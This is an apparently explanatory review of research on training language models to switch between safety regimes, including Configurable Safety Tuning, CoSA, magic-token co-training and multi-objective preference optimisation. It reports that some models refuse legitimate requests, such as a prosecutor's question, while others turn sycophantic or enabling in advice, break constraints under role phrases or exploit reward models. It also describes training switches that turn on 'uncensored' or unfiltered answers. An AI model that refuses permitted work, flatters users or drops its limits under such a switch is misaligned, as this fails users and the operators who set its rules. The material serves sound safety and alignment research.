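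The table below gives average results on tasks from data sources not used in training. Sorensen and colleagues scaled the figures so that their main method scores 1. Lower loss and higher accuracy are better.

| Model | Multiple-choice loss | Multiple-choice accuracy | Free-text loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 1.19 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Instruction-tuned | 2.62 | 0.98 | 1.30 |
| Spectrum Tuning from pretrained weights | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
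| Spectrum Tuning from instruction-tuned weights | 1.08 | 1.02 | 1.05 |

The main version of the method starts from a pretrained model, so it avoids the damage rather than repairing it. The last row is more interesting for someone who already has an assistant, because the same short training, starting from the instruction-tuned weights, removed nearly all of the extra loss.

This doesn't give the company a finished product, because the models trained from pretrained weights did worse than ordinary assistants on general capability tests and often failed to meet requirements such as "in five words". Sorensen and colleagues leave open whether one model can be both steerable and good at chat.

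### The approach a model takes by default

No system prompt covers every situation, and the model falls back on its default regime in the ones left out. Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, studied that default in personal advice, where a good adviser comforts some people and challenges others. They sorted replies into five types. Support, challenge and practical help are the constructive ones. The other two are what they call enabling, which is comfort that encourages people in their mistakes, and harshness that offers no way forward.

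They gave 1,652 requests for advice to four published checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B, from the base model to the final assistant, and had three language models sort the replies into five types. They measured diversity by the effective number of types, which is 1 if every reply is of the same type and 5 if all five are equally common. This number fell from 3.73 in the base model to 2.33 in the final assistant when GPT-5.4-nano classified the replies, but it rose when either of the other two models did.

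| Checkpoint | Judge: GPT-5.4-nano | Judge: Gemma 4 31B | Judge: Qwen3.5 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 3.73 | 2.48 | 2.72 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 2.35 | 2.81 | 2.79 |
| After DPO | 2.10 | 2.99 | 3.01 |
| Final assistant | 2.33 | 3.01 | 3.05 |

The judges disagreed mostly about the border between support and enabling. A second problem, which Kumar and colleagues acknowledge, is that the base model received each request in a question-and-answer template, while the other three checkpoints received it in a chat format. Under GPT-5.4-nano, almost all of the fall in diversity occurs between the base model and the first fine-tuned checkpoint, which is where the format changes. This step comes before DPO, so preference training can't be responsible for that part of the fall.

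The share of the model's replies rated supportive did rise under all three judges, from 27% to 74% with GPT-5.4-nano, from 4% to 37% with Gemma and from 6% to 40% with Qwen.

The base model's variety may not have been very useful anyway. Kumar and colleagues checked whether each reply was the same type as a popular human reply to the same request. Both the base model and the final assistant matched the human type barely more often than chance. The base model showed little ability to choose the right approach, so later training can hardly have destroyed it.

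Restoring variety didn't help either. Kumar and colleagues trained the assistant to imitate human advice, and its replies became about as diverse as people's. But when the human had challenged someone constructively, more than half of the imitations were merely harsh. Human raters ranked the imitation models above the ordinary assistant only about a quarter of the time. The company should be wary of using diversity to measure how well a model can switch regimes.

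### Erased or only hard to reach

Strictly speaking, preference training does not eliminate any answer, because the optimal policy gives every answer some probability. But an instruction can switch the model's behaviour in practice only if it makes the desired answers likely enough to be useful.

Kumar and colleagues tested whether instructions could elicit constructive challenge, which the Olmo assistant rarely offers. They had the assistant respond repeatedly to 77 situations in which a human had pushed back. With an ordinary prompt, six attempts produced at least one constructive challenge in 7.9% of the situations. Adding an explicit description of how comforting or challenging the reply should be, based on what the human had written, raised this to 21.7%. With 64 attempts, the description raised the figure from 20.8% to 45.5%. The assistant could therefore already produce the behaviour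 in some situations, and instructions made it easier to elicit, but in more than half of the 77 situations even 64 guided attempts didn't produce it once.

Those figures slightly understate how well the instructions worked. In many of the 77 situations the human had been harsh, so the description specified a harsh reply, which the researchers counted as a failure. In the 29 situations without this mismatch, guidance raised the success rate over six attempts from 14.9% to 31.9%. That is still low for a behaviour directly requested in the prompt, although a larger model might do better.

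A simple classifier that read the assistant's hidden states before it had written anything identified 75% of the situations that called for a challenge, but the assistant's replies offered one in only 5% of them. A classifier can pick up information that the model never uses, so this gap doesn't show that the model detects the need for a challenge and then suppresses it. A classifier that saw only the input embeddings, the numbers that represent the words before the model has processed them, did nearly as well across all the types of advice, so much of the signal was apparently in the wording of the request.

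More training did bring out the behaviour. Kumar and colleagues' best method trained the assistant to imitate model-written replies that took the same approach as the human ones, then used reinforcement learning to improve quality. The resulting model pushed back in 51% of the cases where a judge thought it should. Human raters expected its advice to help more in the long run than the ordinary assistant's, but they also saw more potential for harm in it.

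The *Spectrum Tuning* result, in which a short round of training removed most of the extra loss, is also consistent with steerability being present but hard to reach. It isn't proof, because 39,000 sequences may be enough to teach the skill again from scratch. Experiments that leave the weights unchanged give better evidence. DeepSeek-V3 gave unsafe outputs four times in five without a role and almost never after the critics' feedback, so that checkpoint could already produce the cautious answers. The models that broke their constraints under a role phrase had usually obeyed the same constraints without one. In both cases the prompt determined whether the model used an ability it already had.

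None of these studies can show how much of the difficulty comes from preference training. Sorensen and colleagues compare pretrained models with finished assistants, which have been through supervised fine-tuning and often reinforcement learning as well. Zhou and colleagues and Ji and colleagues test only finished models. The DPO step in Olmo 3 comes closest to a separate measurement, because the checkpoints before and after it both received requests in a chat format. Support became more common after that step under all three judges, rising from 70% to 78% under GPT-5.4-nano and by more under the other two. This shows that the default shifted after one DPO run, but not whether the model also became harder to instruct. Gallego provides more direct evidence of that effect, finding that DPO made two models less willing to follow an instruction to answer without restrictions, which is the kind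 of instruction the moderators would need.

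## Training several named regimes into one checkpoint

The DPO runs that made two models less willing to answer without restrictions were half of an experiment. In the other half, Gallego trained fresh copies of both models on the same answers, but included the name of the relevant regime in each training example. These copies answered with or without restrictions, depending on the system prompt. This method, which Gallego named Configurable Safety Tuning, is the simplest version of the company's second option, training the choice of regime into the checkpoint. Later methods extend it to graded settings, written rule sets and random strings.

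### One pair of answers, two training examples

Configurable Safety Tuning needs no human labellers. A model answers a harmful request freely, criticises its answer and rewrites it to be harmless. Ordinary DPO would use this pair of answers once, with the rewrite as the chosen answer. Configurable Safety Tuning uses the pair under two system prompts. The rewrite is chosen when the prompt asks for a harmless assistant, and the preference is reversed when the prompt is "You are an uncensored AI assistant".

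The company already has a suitable pair in answers A and B, and could turn it into these two examples:

| System prompt | User's message | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| You are a tutor for schoolchildren. | The pasted insult and "What does this mean?" | A (does not repeat the slur) | B (spells it out) |
| You assist content moderators. | The same | B | A |

The loss is the DPO loss with one more symbol. Here x is only the user's message, and s is the system prompt:

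L = −E[ log σ( β log(π(y_w|x, s) / π_ref(y_w|x, s)) − β log(π(y_l|x, s) / π_ref(y_l|x, s)) ) ]

Reversing the pair forces the model to use the system prompt. Let d(s) be the expression inside σ when A is the chosen answer, which measures how far training has moved the model towards A and away from B under prompt s. Together the two examples contribute −log σ(d(tutor)) − log σ(−d(moderator)) to the loss. A model that ignores the system prompt has the same d in both terms, so the lowest sum it can reach is 2 ln 2, or about 1.39, at d = 0, where its relative preference for A over B is the same as the reference model's. The sum can fall below that only if d is higher under the tutor's prompt than under the moderators'. A general habit, such as always preferring the longer answer, doesn't help because each answer is chosen once and rejected once.

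Gallego tested the method on two open models, OpenHermes 7B and SOLAR 10.7B, with prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. GPT-4 classified each answer as safe or uncensored.

| Model | Safe when told to be harmless | Uncensored when told to be uncensored |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes, untrained | 73% | 85% |
| OpenHermes, DPO | 96% | 12% |
| OpenHermes, Configurable Safety Tuning | 100% | 100% |
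| SOLAR, untrained | 88% | 65% |
| SOLAR, DPO | 100% | 0% |
| SOLAR, Configurable Safety Tuning | 100% | 96% |

Every ordinary DPO example had the harmless system prompt as its label, but the models carried the caution over to the uncensored prompt. Training with a label that never varies doesn't train a model to behave differently when the label changes, so it wouldn't be enough for the company to write "tutor" on the tutor's examples and leave out the moderators' examples.

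After training with this method, the average score on four general benchmarks rose from 66.2 to 68.6 for OpenHermes and stayed at about 74 for SOLAR. Gallego also added a second switch, between an honest assistant and a role-played character, and both switches then worked at least 92% of the time. The scores are not very stable, though. The untrained SOLAR model gave uncensored answers 65% of the time in the first experiment and 38% in the second, which is a reason to ignore small differences but not the one between 0% and 96%.

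Reversing a preference pair is only right where the two regimes disagree. If a child and a moderator both ask what seven times eight is, reversing the pair teaches the model to give one of them a wrong answer. The company would have to reverse the pairs on which its guidelines conflict and repeat the others unchanged under both prompts.

### From two settings to a scale

Two opposite prompts also don't cover the behaviours between them. Suppose the company adds a third product, for teachers preparing lessons on online abuse. It should name a slur when the lesson depends on it, but not list every disguised spelling. *Configurable Preference Tuning with Rubric-Guided Synthetic Data* (Gallego, 2025) builds intermediate settings from rubrics, which are written marking schemes.

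For each rubric and writing task, a stronger model produces answers aimed at different scores. It also condenses each combination of rubric and score into a system prompt of two or three sentences. For one rubric, which rewards unconventional writing, the top score becomes an instruction to write something fragmented and illogical, and the low score becomes an instruction to write clearly and conventionally. Each score is a target, so a low score doesn't mean a bad answer. Each pair of answers then goes into the training data twice, with the preference reversed the second time, as before.

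The stronger models could hit their targets. When they aimed for a low score, a separate judge model gave them 14 and 23 out of 100 on average, and when they aimed for an extremely high one, it gave them 96 and 98. Gallego then used four rubrics at three levels to make a very small dataset of 900 training examples, and trained five models on it with adapters. An answer counted as correct if the judge's score fell in the intended band. Accuracy rose from 52–68% before training to 76–83% after.

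Qwen3-4B and Phi-4 14B could already follow the scale before training. The judge's scores for their answers had rank correlations of 0.90 and 0.92 with the requested levels, so the answers were in nearly the right order, but they often missed the band. Training gave these models finer control.

The experiment covered only writing style. None of the rubrics forbade anything, and the test used the same rubrics and levels as the training. A rubric for how explicitly to discuss abuse could work the same way, but the experiment doesn't show that a cautious model could write at the most explicit level, or that the least explicit level would be safe enough for children.

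### Written safety configurations

The company's guidelines are longer than three sentences, and its lawyers will want to change them. *Controllable Safety Alignment* (CoSA; Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues, 2024) puts an entire written rule set, called a safety config, in the system prompt and trains the model to follow whichever one is there. One example config, for a game developer, permits slurs, threats, blood and dead bodies but prohibits severed limbs.

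The training data begin with ordinary and risky user prompts from two public datasets. Zhang and colleagues grouped the prompts by topic and derived eight risk categories, including violence, privacy violations, and discrimination and verbal abuse. Each training configuration allows a subset of the eight, so there are 256 possible configurations. Each can be written in ten hand-made templates, giving 2,560 possible texts.

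A random configuration would often be irrelevant to its prompt, so Zhang and colleagues first had GPT-4 identify the risks in each prompt and then chose four configurations to go with it. One allows no risks, one allows only some of the risks in the prompt, one allows all of them plus others, and one allows a set that overlaps with them only partly or not at all. The same prompt therefore appears both with rules that permit a full answer and with rules that don't, which serves the same purpose as Gallego's reversed pairs.

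GPT-4o and a copy of it with its refusals trained away then wrote several answers to each prompt. A judge model listed the risks in each answer and checked whether it addressed the request. Each allowed category of risk in an answer adds 0.1 points to its penalty, each disallowed category adds 3, and failing to address the request adds 1. The chosen answer must contain no disallowed risk and have a lower penalty than the rejected one. In one training example, the configuration allows only financial crime, and the user asks how to steal somebody's identity. A full answer involves both financial crime and a privacy violation, so its penalty is 3.1, and a refusal is preferred because its penalty is only 1.

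In the running example, this scoring gives a result the company might not expect. The tutor's configuration allows no risks, and the moderators' configuration allows verbal abuse.

| Answer | Cost under the tutor's configuration | Cost under the moderators' configuration |
|---|---|---|
| A, explains without repeating the slur | 0 | 0 |
| B, spells the slur out and explains it | 3 | 0.1 |
| A refusal | 1 | 1 |

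A wins under both configurations. B would win for the moderators only if the judge decided that A doesn't address the request, but A does explain what the message means. Under the scoring, a configuration only permits risky content when an answer needs it. The moderators' guidelines require the exact word, so the company would have to add a penalty for leaving it out.

Zhang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 122,000 pairs of this kind, first by supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers and then by DPO. To measure the result, they defined a CoSA score. Each answer gets a helpfulness rating between 0 and 1, multiplied by +1 if the configuration allows everything in it and by −1 if not, and the score is the average of these products. A helpful answer that breaks the rules therefore subtracts as much as an equally helpful permitted answer adds. A refusal scores zero, so a model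 can't do well by refusing everything. One weakness is that the score treats refusing a child's forbidden request the same as refusing a moderator's legitimate one.

Before training anything, Zhang and colleagues tried giving the model the configuration and some worked examples. This helped Llama a little, but the gains levelled off at around 15 examples. GPT-4o-mini's score fell from 0.281 on its own to 0.251 with the configuration in its prompt, and to 0.222 with five examples as well. Some failures were too strict and others too permissive. When a public prosecutor's configuration allowed discussion of how offenders choose victims, Llama Instruct still refused to consider why the victims in a case were all male students of colour. Another Llama model, which had only been through supervised fine-tuning, wrote a story about a cosy bar with cold beer even though the configuration, for a publisher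 in the Arab world, banned alcohol. The CoSA model answered the prosecutor's question and wrote about a bar that served juice, coffee and tea.

| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Score, seen configurations | Score, unseen configurations | Helpful but disallowed, seen | Helpful but disallowed, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration in the prompt | 0.182 | 0.091 | 2.0% | 2.9% |
| Configuration and five examples | 0.217 | 0.141 | 1.8% | 3.0% |
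| CoSA, supervised fine-tuning only | 0.238 | 0.189 | 17.2% | 15.8% |
| CoSA, with DPO | 0.408 | 0.293 | 5.2% | 8.0% |

Supervised fine-tuning trained the model to give answers that its configuration newly allowed, and DPO trained it to stay within the configuration's limits. Even so, the finished model broke its configuration more often than the untrained one had. That trade-off is reasonable for moderators but worrying for the tutor. Zhang and colleagues also tried filtering the untrained models' answers with the same GPT-4o judge that scored the test, so that no disallowed answer got through. The best of these combinations scored only 0.306 on seen configurations, because the filter could block bad answers but couldn't supply good ones that the model hadn't written.

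Training away a model's refusals didn't solve the problem either. GPT-4o without refusals scored 0.226 on seen configurations, lower than ordinary GPT-4o at 0.264, because about a quarter of its answers were helpful but disallowed. Following a configuration evidently takes more than not refusing, and it may also take a fairly large change to the weights. When Zhang and colleagues trained only adapters, the model scored 0.280 on seen configurations, compared with 0.408 when they trained all the weights. Full training lowered the average on general capability tests from 75.2 to 74.3.

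### Three answers and three random strings

The selector can also be a control token. *Efficient Switchable Safety Control in LLMs via Magic-Token-Guided Co-Training* (Si, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses "magic tokens", which are strings of eight random letters and digits. The server puts one in the system prompt.

They first had Qwen3-8B, the model they intended to train, generate three answers to each risky prompt in a single call. The positive answer is lawful and constructive, the negative one is unfiltered, and the rejective one is a short refusal. When the prompt asked how to make an untraceable weapon, for instance, the positive answer explained why this is illegal and redirected the user, the negative answer began giving instructions, and the rejective answer declined. Each answer became a training example paired with the string for its type.

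Training was ordinary supervised fine-tuning, with no reward model or rejected answers. The loss for each example is −log p(y|x, s), where s is now the random string. The English version used about 11,000 prompts with three answers each, plus nearly 40,000 general conversations to preserve the model's other abilities. Si and colleagues changed the model's weights to give the strings a meaning, whereas *MOSAIC* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) learns the tokens and leaves the model frozen.

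Si and colleagues scored the positive regime by giving a harmful answer 0 points, a refusal 1 and a safe, constructive answer 2, then scaling the average to a maximum of 100. On five English test sets, the magic-token model, trained on all three regimes with supervised fine-tuning alone, scored 97.55. A model trained only on the positive answers scored 93.03. Adding a DPO stage to that model, with the other two kinds of answer as rejected examples, raised its score to 97.58, about the same as the magic-token model's.

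Training the model to give harmful answers under one string was associated with safer answers under another. Training on all three kinds of answer together may have made the boundaries between them clearer. But the magic-token model was also trained on three times as many safety examples as the model trained only on positive answers, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

The result also seems to conflict with CoSA, where fine-tuning without DPO left many disallowed answers. The most likely reason for the difference is the number of regimes. With only three, a model just has to memorise three strings, each tied to one kind of answer, whereas CoSA's model has to work out from a paragraph of text which parts of an answer are acceptable.

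For switching, the more useful figures compare the regime selected with the kind of answer the model gave, averaged over the same five test sets:

| Regime selected | Positive answers | Negative answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 95.8% | 0.6% | 3.6% |
| Negative | 31.8% | 67.8% | 0.4% |
| Rejective | 11.4% | 0.0% | 88.6% |

The permissive (negative) regime was the least reliable. Some of its misses are harmless, since one of the test sets, XSTest, consists mostly of safe prompts that only sound dangerous and give the model little opportunity to produce a harmful answer. But even on XSTest's unsafe prompts, the regime produced a negative answer only 71% of the time. The leakage that matters for the tutor was much smaller, at 0.6% on average and 3% on jailbreaks.

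Neither figure applies directly to the company. The moderators want accurate analysis of abuse, which is very different from unfiltered help with weapons, so a model might adopt their regime more readily. But the tutor has to avoid words that an ordinary safety judge could well accept in an explanation.

Both sets of results rely on labels from Si and colleagues' own classifier. They checked 2,540 of its labels by hand and agreed with 97.5% of them. They also used a vote among three publicly available safety models to assess a later version, trained on American and Chinese policies together. In the positive regime, 97.4% of that version's answers were judged safe, compared with 70.8% for the original Qwen3-8B, but its helpfulness rating was 0.22, down from 0.50 for the original. Part of that drop is intended, because the rating gives credit for fulfilling harmful requests. They did not use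 the three safety models to repeat the test of switching between all three regimes, so the on-target rates rely only on their own classifier.

The claim about a "safety alignment margin" is weaker. Si and colleagues measured how well a model's scores for every possible first token of an answer separated positive, negative and refusing answers. The measure runs from −1 to 1, with values near zero meaning that the groups overlap. The magic-token model scored 0.131, Qwen3-8B 0.033 and the DPO model −0.013. But the magic-token figure pools 3,000 answers written under three different strings, while each baseline figure comes from 1,000 answers written under one ordinary setting. Si and colleagues acknowledge that a margin doesn't naturally apply to a model with one regime. With no string, their own model scored 0.031, about the same as Qwen3-8B. A fairer comparison would give the baselines three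 system prompts too. The margin shows that different strings lead to different opening words, which is useful but is little evidence of resistance to attack.

### Reading rules or recognising regimes

The company knew about the two products before training, so it could label examples of both. The teachers' product comes later. Whether the company has to retrain for it depends on whether the model learned to read a rule set and apply it, or only to recognise the ones it was trained on.

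A random string doesn't describe the regime it selects, so every new regime needs new training. The two methods from Gallego use readable prompts, but their tests of safety and style used only prompts and rubrics from the training data, so a model that treated those prompts as arbitrary codes would have passed.

CoSA's unseen configurations are a better test. Zhang and colleagues kept three categories (weapons, drugs and sexual content) out of training and then tested configurations that allowed them. The trained model scored 0.408 on seen configurations and 0.293 on unseen ones. The untrained model's score also fell, from 0.182 to 0.091, so the unseen tests were probably harder. Most of the benefit of training carried over to the unseen configurations. Training raised the score by 0.226 on seen configurations and by 0.202 on unseen ones. Compared with the untrained model given five examples,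 the gains were 0.191 and 0.152.

Still, the new configurations came from the same kind of template, with a new category filled in. Real rule sets make finer distinctions, such as the game developer's line between a dead body and a severed limb. Zhang and colleagues wrote five such rule sets with help from professional red-teamers, who test models by trying to make them misbehave, and prepared 40 prompts for each. On this benchmark, CoSApien, the trained model scored 0.597, and 8% of its answers were helpful but disallowed. A Llama model given five examples scored 0.363, with 23.5% helpful but disallowed. This is good evidence that the training generalises beyond its templates, although one person rated all the answers, and the comparison model was a different version of Llama from the one trained with CoSA. Both models did worst on requests that the rules only partly allowed.

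In *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment*, Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model to read a configuration along with the conversation. For each conversation, another model generated one new rule that the answer would break and one that would permit it. The researchers added these rules to some training configurations and randomly dropped other rules, so the correct verdict on the same answer kept changing.

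They then trained a second version without the invented and dropped rules. The scores below are F1, which combines the share of violations a model catches with the share of the violations it reports that are real, and is 1 for a perfect judge.

| Model | BeaverTails (familiar rules) | CoSApien (new rules) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, untrained | 0.762 | 0.814 |
| Trained without varied configurations | 0.910 | 0.815 |
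| Trained with varied configurations | 0.911 | 0.946 |

The two trained versions performed the same on familiar rules, but the version trained without varied configurations was no better than the untrained model on new ones. A company that tested only its existing regimes would have missed this difference. Training on two fixed system prompts, however many examples each has, therefore prepares a model poorly for a third.

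Even the better version responded far more to explicit permissions than to deleted rules. It labelled answers that broke a rule in the configuration unsafe 84% of the time. Deleting the rule lowered that rate by only 12.5 points, while replacing it with an explicit permission lowered it by 70.8 points. The model seems to have kept a general standard of what is unsafe, which mainly an explicit permission could override. An assistant may behave differently from a reward model, but the moderators' prompt should probably state that the assistant may quote slurs, rather than just omit the tutor's ban.

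The magic-token team has moved towards written rules too. In *Beyond Static Alignment*, Si, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to read a policy that lists risk labels and assigns each one an action. The possible actions are to comply with the request, guide the user towards something safer or, for some labels, refuse. Before answering, the model writes down which label applies and the action assigned to it. The policy cannot change how the model handles a fixed set of grave risks, such as terrorism and child exploitation.

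Their test used 5,361 requests under five labels that were absent from the training data. For each request, they randomly set the policy to either comply or guide, so a model with one fixed behaviour would be wrong about half the time. The trained model's CoSA score was 0.557. The next best was gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, at 0.425. Si and colleagues also trained a version that skipped the step of naming the label and looking up the action, and it scored only 0.234.

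The trained model's whole advantage over gpt-oss-20b came from the permissive half of the test, where it scored 0.885 against 0.541. When the policy was to guide, it scored lower, at 0.228 against 0.309. This is encouraging for the moderators, because prompts alone had trouble producing permissive behaviour. But Si and colleagues' in-house model generated both the test requests and much of the training data, so the test covered new labels but not a new style of request.

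Naming the label mattered much less on CoSApien, where the model scored 0.680 with that step and 0.640 without it. The team's earlier model, kept in its constructive mode throughout, scored 0.685. A model can apparently achieve a high average on CoSApien without much switching, so the result on new labels is more informative.

The model labels the request before acting on it, much as a person would look up the relevant entry in an unfamiliar rulebook. This takes extra computation, and a wrong label leads to a wrong action, but it lets the company inspect the label. If the teachers' assistant refuses to name a slur, for example, the company can read the label to see whether the assistant misclassified the request or ignored the policy.

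Other work on safety classifiers is consistent with a model learning to read new rules within a familiar scheme. *BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, withheld a tenth of the safety rules from a classifier's training. Supplying the missing rule at inference improved the classifier's judgements, but the paper describes entirely new policy frameworks as a separate challenge.

*SafePyramid* (2026) tests that harder case. It rewrites each policy in a fictional framework with invented concepts, terms and rules, so that a model can't rely on what it already associates with words like "hate speech" or "violence". *SafePyramid* acknowledges that no organisation writes its guidelines that way, but a moderation team's private vocabulary of severity codes and exemptions comes fairly close. Before committing to this approach, the company could run a simpler version of the test by leaving one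 complete rule set out of training and checking whether the model follows it from the text alone.

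## Training an adjustable trade-off between objectives

A written rule set suits products that differ in what they allow, but the teachers' assistant differs from the company's other two products mainly in degree. It should be franker than the tutor and more careful than the moderation assistant, and the company may want to adjust it slightly after complaints. In such cases, developers can treat regimes as points on a scale. They score answers on several objectives, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, weight each objective, and train one model that takes the weights as input.

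### Weighted sums and the Pareto front

Each objective k has its own reward function r_k and a weight w_k. The weights are never negative and add up to one. Training maximises

E[Σ w_k r_k(x, y)] − β · KL(π(·|x, w) ‖ π_ref(·|x))

This is the RLHF objective with a weighted sum in place of the single reward, so the optimum has the same form as before, with the weighted sum in the exponent. The weights are part of the input, so each setting has its own optimum, as each of the labels "tutor" and "moderator" did.

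Researchers judge the results against the Pareto front, the set of trade-offs where improving one objective means getting worse on another. A good adjustable model produces results that are close to the front and well spread along it, since a model that gives the same trade-off at every setting isn't adjustable, even if that trade-off is excellent.

Suppose the company's reward functions score three replies to the pasted insult as follows:

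| Reply | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Frank: spells the slur out and explains it | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Cautious: explains without repeating the slur | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Compromise: prints the first letter and asterisks | 0.65 | 0.45 |

No reply beats another on both scores, so all three are on the Pareto front if the model has to settle on a single reply. Let w be the weight on helpfulness. With no KL penalty, the optimal policy always gives the reply with the highest weighted sum. That sum is 0.2 + 0.7w for the frank reply, 0.8 − 0.3w for the cautious reply and 0.45 + 0.2w for the compromise. The frank reply has the highest sum when w is above 0.6, and the cautious reply has the highest when w is below 0.6. The compromise never has the highest sum, because it beats the frank reply only when w is below 0.5 and the cautious reply only when w is above 0.7.

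Raising w from 0 to 1 therefore switches the model from the cautious reply to the frank one without ever producing the compromise. On a graph of the two scores, the compromise lies below the straight line between the other two replies, and a weighted sum never selects a point there. A model that chose between the frank and cautious replies by tossing a coin would average 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.5 for harmlessness, which is better than the compromise on both. It would therefore score higher on the company's formula, although half the teachers would get the full slur and the other half wouldn't get it at all.

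A compromise can win if its scores are high enough. If the reply with asterisks scored 0.6 for harmlessness, it would have the highest weighted score when w was between about 0.57 and 0.62. *Conditional Language Policy* (Wang, Kidambi and colleagues, 2024) gives a clearer example. Two answers each score 1 on a different objective and 0 on the other, while a third scores 0.75 on both. With equal weights, the third wins by 0.75 to 0.5. Whether intermediate weights produce intermediate behaviour therefore depends on the scores of the available answers, which the person choosing the weights may never see.

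### One model for each weighting

The earliest versions of this approach produced a separate checkpoint for each weighting of the objectives. In multi-objective RLHF, developers train a reward model for each objective, fix the weights, and run ordinary RLHF on the weighted sum of the rewards. Changing the weights requires another run. If the weights sum to 1 and vary in steps of 0.1, there are 11 possible weightings for two objectives, 66 for three, and 286 for four.

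Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, made each run cheaper with multi-objective direct preference optimisation, or MODPO. Suppose the comparisons record which answer is more helpful, and a reward model already exists for harmlessness. The model being trained has to represent the weighted reward R = w·r_help + (1 − w)·r_harmless, but the labels depend only on r_help. Rearranging gives r_help = (R − (1 − w)·r_harmless)/w. As in DPO, R can be written in terms of the policy's own probabilities, and the loss becomes

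L = −E[ log σ( (β·d − (1 − w)·m) / w ) ]

Here d is the chosen answer's value of log(π/π_ref) minus the rejected answer's, and m is the chosen answer's harmlessness score minus the rejected answer's. If the chosen answer is much less harmless than the rejected one, m is negative and the loss is smaller, so training pushes the model less strongly towards the chosen answer. When w is 1, the loss is the same as in ordinary DPO.

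In experiments on safety, Zhou, Liu and colleagues trained models at six weightings of helpfulness and harmlessness. MODPO's Pareto front was at least as good as that of multi-objective RLHF, slightly stronger on helpfulness and slightly weaker on harmlessness. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning does well on harmlessness because models can easily achieve it by refusing requests. Each MODPO model took 4.0 GPU hours to train, compared with 13.8 for RLHF. On a question-answering task, the figures were 9.4 and 34.0.

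Even a family of models that takes little compute to train leaves gaps between its weightings. In *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, Tsoi and Dönmez (2026) trained 7-billion-parameter MODPO models at a few weightings and then tried to cover those in between. Using the nearest trained model helped, as did averaging the adapters of the two neighbouring models, but neither method consistently matched a model trained at the new weighting.

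### Target scores in the prompt

In *Controllable Preference Optimization*, Guo, Cui and colleagues (2024) trained one model to adjust its behaviour to a setting in the prompt. A marker such as "Helpfulness: 5" specifies a target score instead of a weight.

Training has two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to produce each answer after markers that give the answer's own ratings. In the DPO stage that follows, the prompt's markers help determine which answer is preferred. Each answer's score is a weighted sum over the objectives. An objective with a marker contributes −λ·|p − c|, where p is the answer's rating, c is the target and λ scales the penalty for missing it. An objective without a marker contributes p, so higher is better. The answer with the higher score is preferred, and the model is trained with the usual DPO update.

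Setting a target for each objective can select a reply that no weighting of the objectives can. If the company set both targets to the compromise reply's scores, that reply would have no shortfall and would be selected.

However, Guo and colleagues mainly tested the highest scores their model could reach. They trained Mistral-7B and measured helpfulness on general questions, honesty on questions that tend to draw false claims, and harmlessness on 200 jailbreak prompts. GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 10. The baselines included Curry-DPO, which trains on the objectives one after another.

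| Method and setting | Helpfulness | Honesty | Harmlessness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 5.99 | 8.02 | 5.14 | 6.38 |
| Curry-DPO | 6.90 | 8.22 | 5.02 | 6.71 |
| Controllable, helpfulness 5 | 7.11 | 8.30 | 3.37 | 6.26 |
| Controllable, honesty 5 | 6.22 | 8.66 | 5.27 | 6.71 |
| Controllable, harmlessness 5 | 4.09 | 6.37 | 7.30 | 5.92 |
| Controllable, best setting for each test | 7.11 | 8.66 | 7.30 | 7.69 |

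The headline result, 7.69 in the last row, comes from changing the marker to suit each test. No single marker does better than Curry-DPO. The comparison is still reasonable for a company that knows which product it is serving. But the tutor has to be both safe and good at teaching, and the harmlessness marker lowered helpfulness to 4.09. Combining markers may work better. In one example from Guo and colleagues, a user asked how to hide money from the police. With helpfulness and honesty set to 5, the model suggested offshore accounts and shell companies. With harmlessness also set to 5, it discouraged the idea and described legal ways to manage wealth.

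### Weights in the prompt

Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO*, put the weights themselves in the prompt. Their method, MO-ODPO, repeats the following step:

1. Draw a random set of weights, round them to one decimal place, and write them above the user's message, for example "Helpfulness: 0.8, Harmlessness: 0.2".
2. Have the current model write two answers.
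3. Score both answers on every objective, using reward models that see the message but not the weights.
4. Add up each answer's scores with the drawn weights, and treat the answer with the higher total as preferred.
5. Make a DPO update on that pair.

Of the frank and cautious replies, the frank one scores higher at a helpfulness weight of 0.8 (0.76 to 0.56), and the cautious one scores higher at 0.2 (0.74 to 0.34). The method therefore creates reversed pairs like Gallego's automatically, and only where changing the weights changes which reply scores higher. It also doesn't need a dataset that rates the same answers on every objective.

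Gupta and colleagues trained two sizes of Google's PaLM 2 on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and on a summarisation task. They compared MO-ODPO with four baselines:

- averaging specialist models trained by reinforcement learning;
- averaging specialists trained by online DPO;
- reinforcement learning with the weights in the prompt;
- supervised fine-tuning with target rewards in the prompt.

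Over 11 weightings, MO-ODPO's Pareto front dominated those of all the baselines except the averaged DPO specialists. These reached higher scores on each single objective, but the researchers considered their trade-off worse. The scores came from the reward models used in training, which a model can learn to exploit, so Gupta and colleagues also had Gemini 1.0 Ultra compare 1,000 responses from each method at weights of 0.8 and 0.2. MO-ODPO's win rate was 3–15% higher than the baselines', with the smallest lead over reinforcement learning with weights in the prompt.

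*Steerable Alignment with Conditional Multiobjective Preference Optimization* (Manyika, 2024) reports that one DPO model conditioned on attributes such as helpfulness and humour produced better responses than separate DPO models for each attribute.

### Weights that change the parameters

Conditional Language Policy applies the setting to the model's parameters. It stores a separate copy of some parameters for each objective and shares the rest. In each training step, Wang and colleagues draw a prompt and a set of weights for the objectives, then average the copies with those weights. The averaged model writes an answer, and reinforcement learning updates the copies and the shared parameters according to the answer's weighted reward minus the KL penalty. At inference, the company averages the copies once with its chosen weights and runs the result as an ordinary model. The copies are trained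 to work in combination, unlike specialists that are trained separately and then merged.

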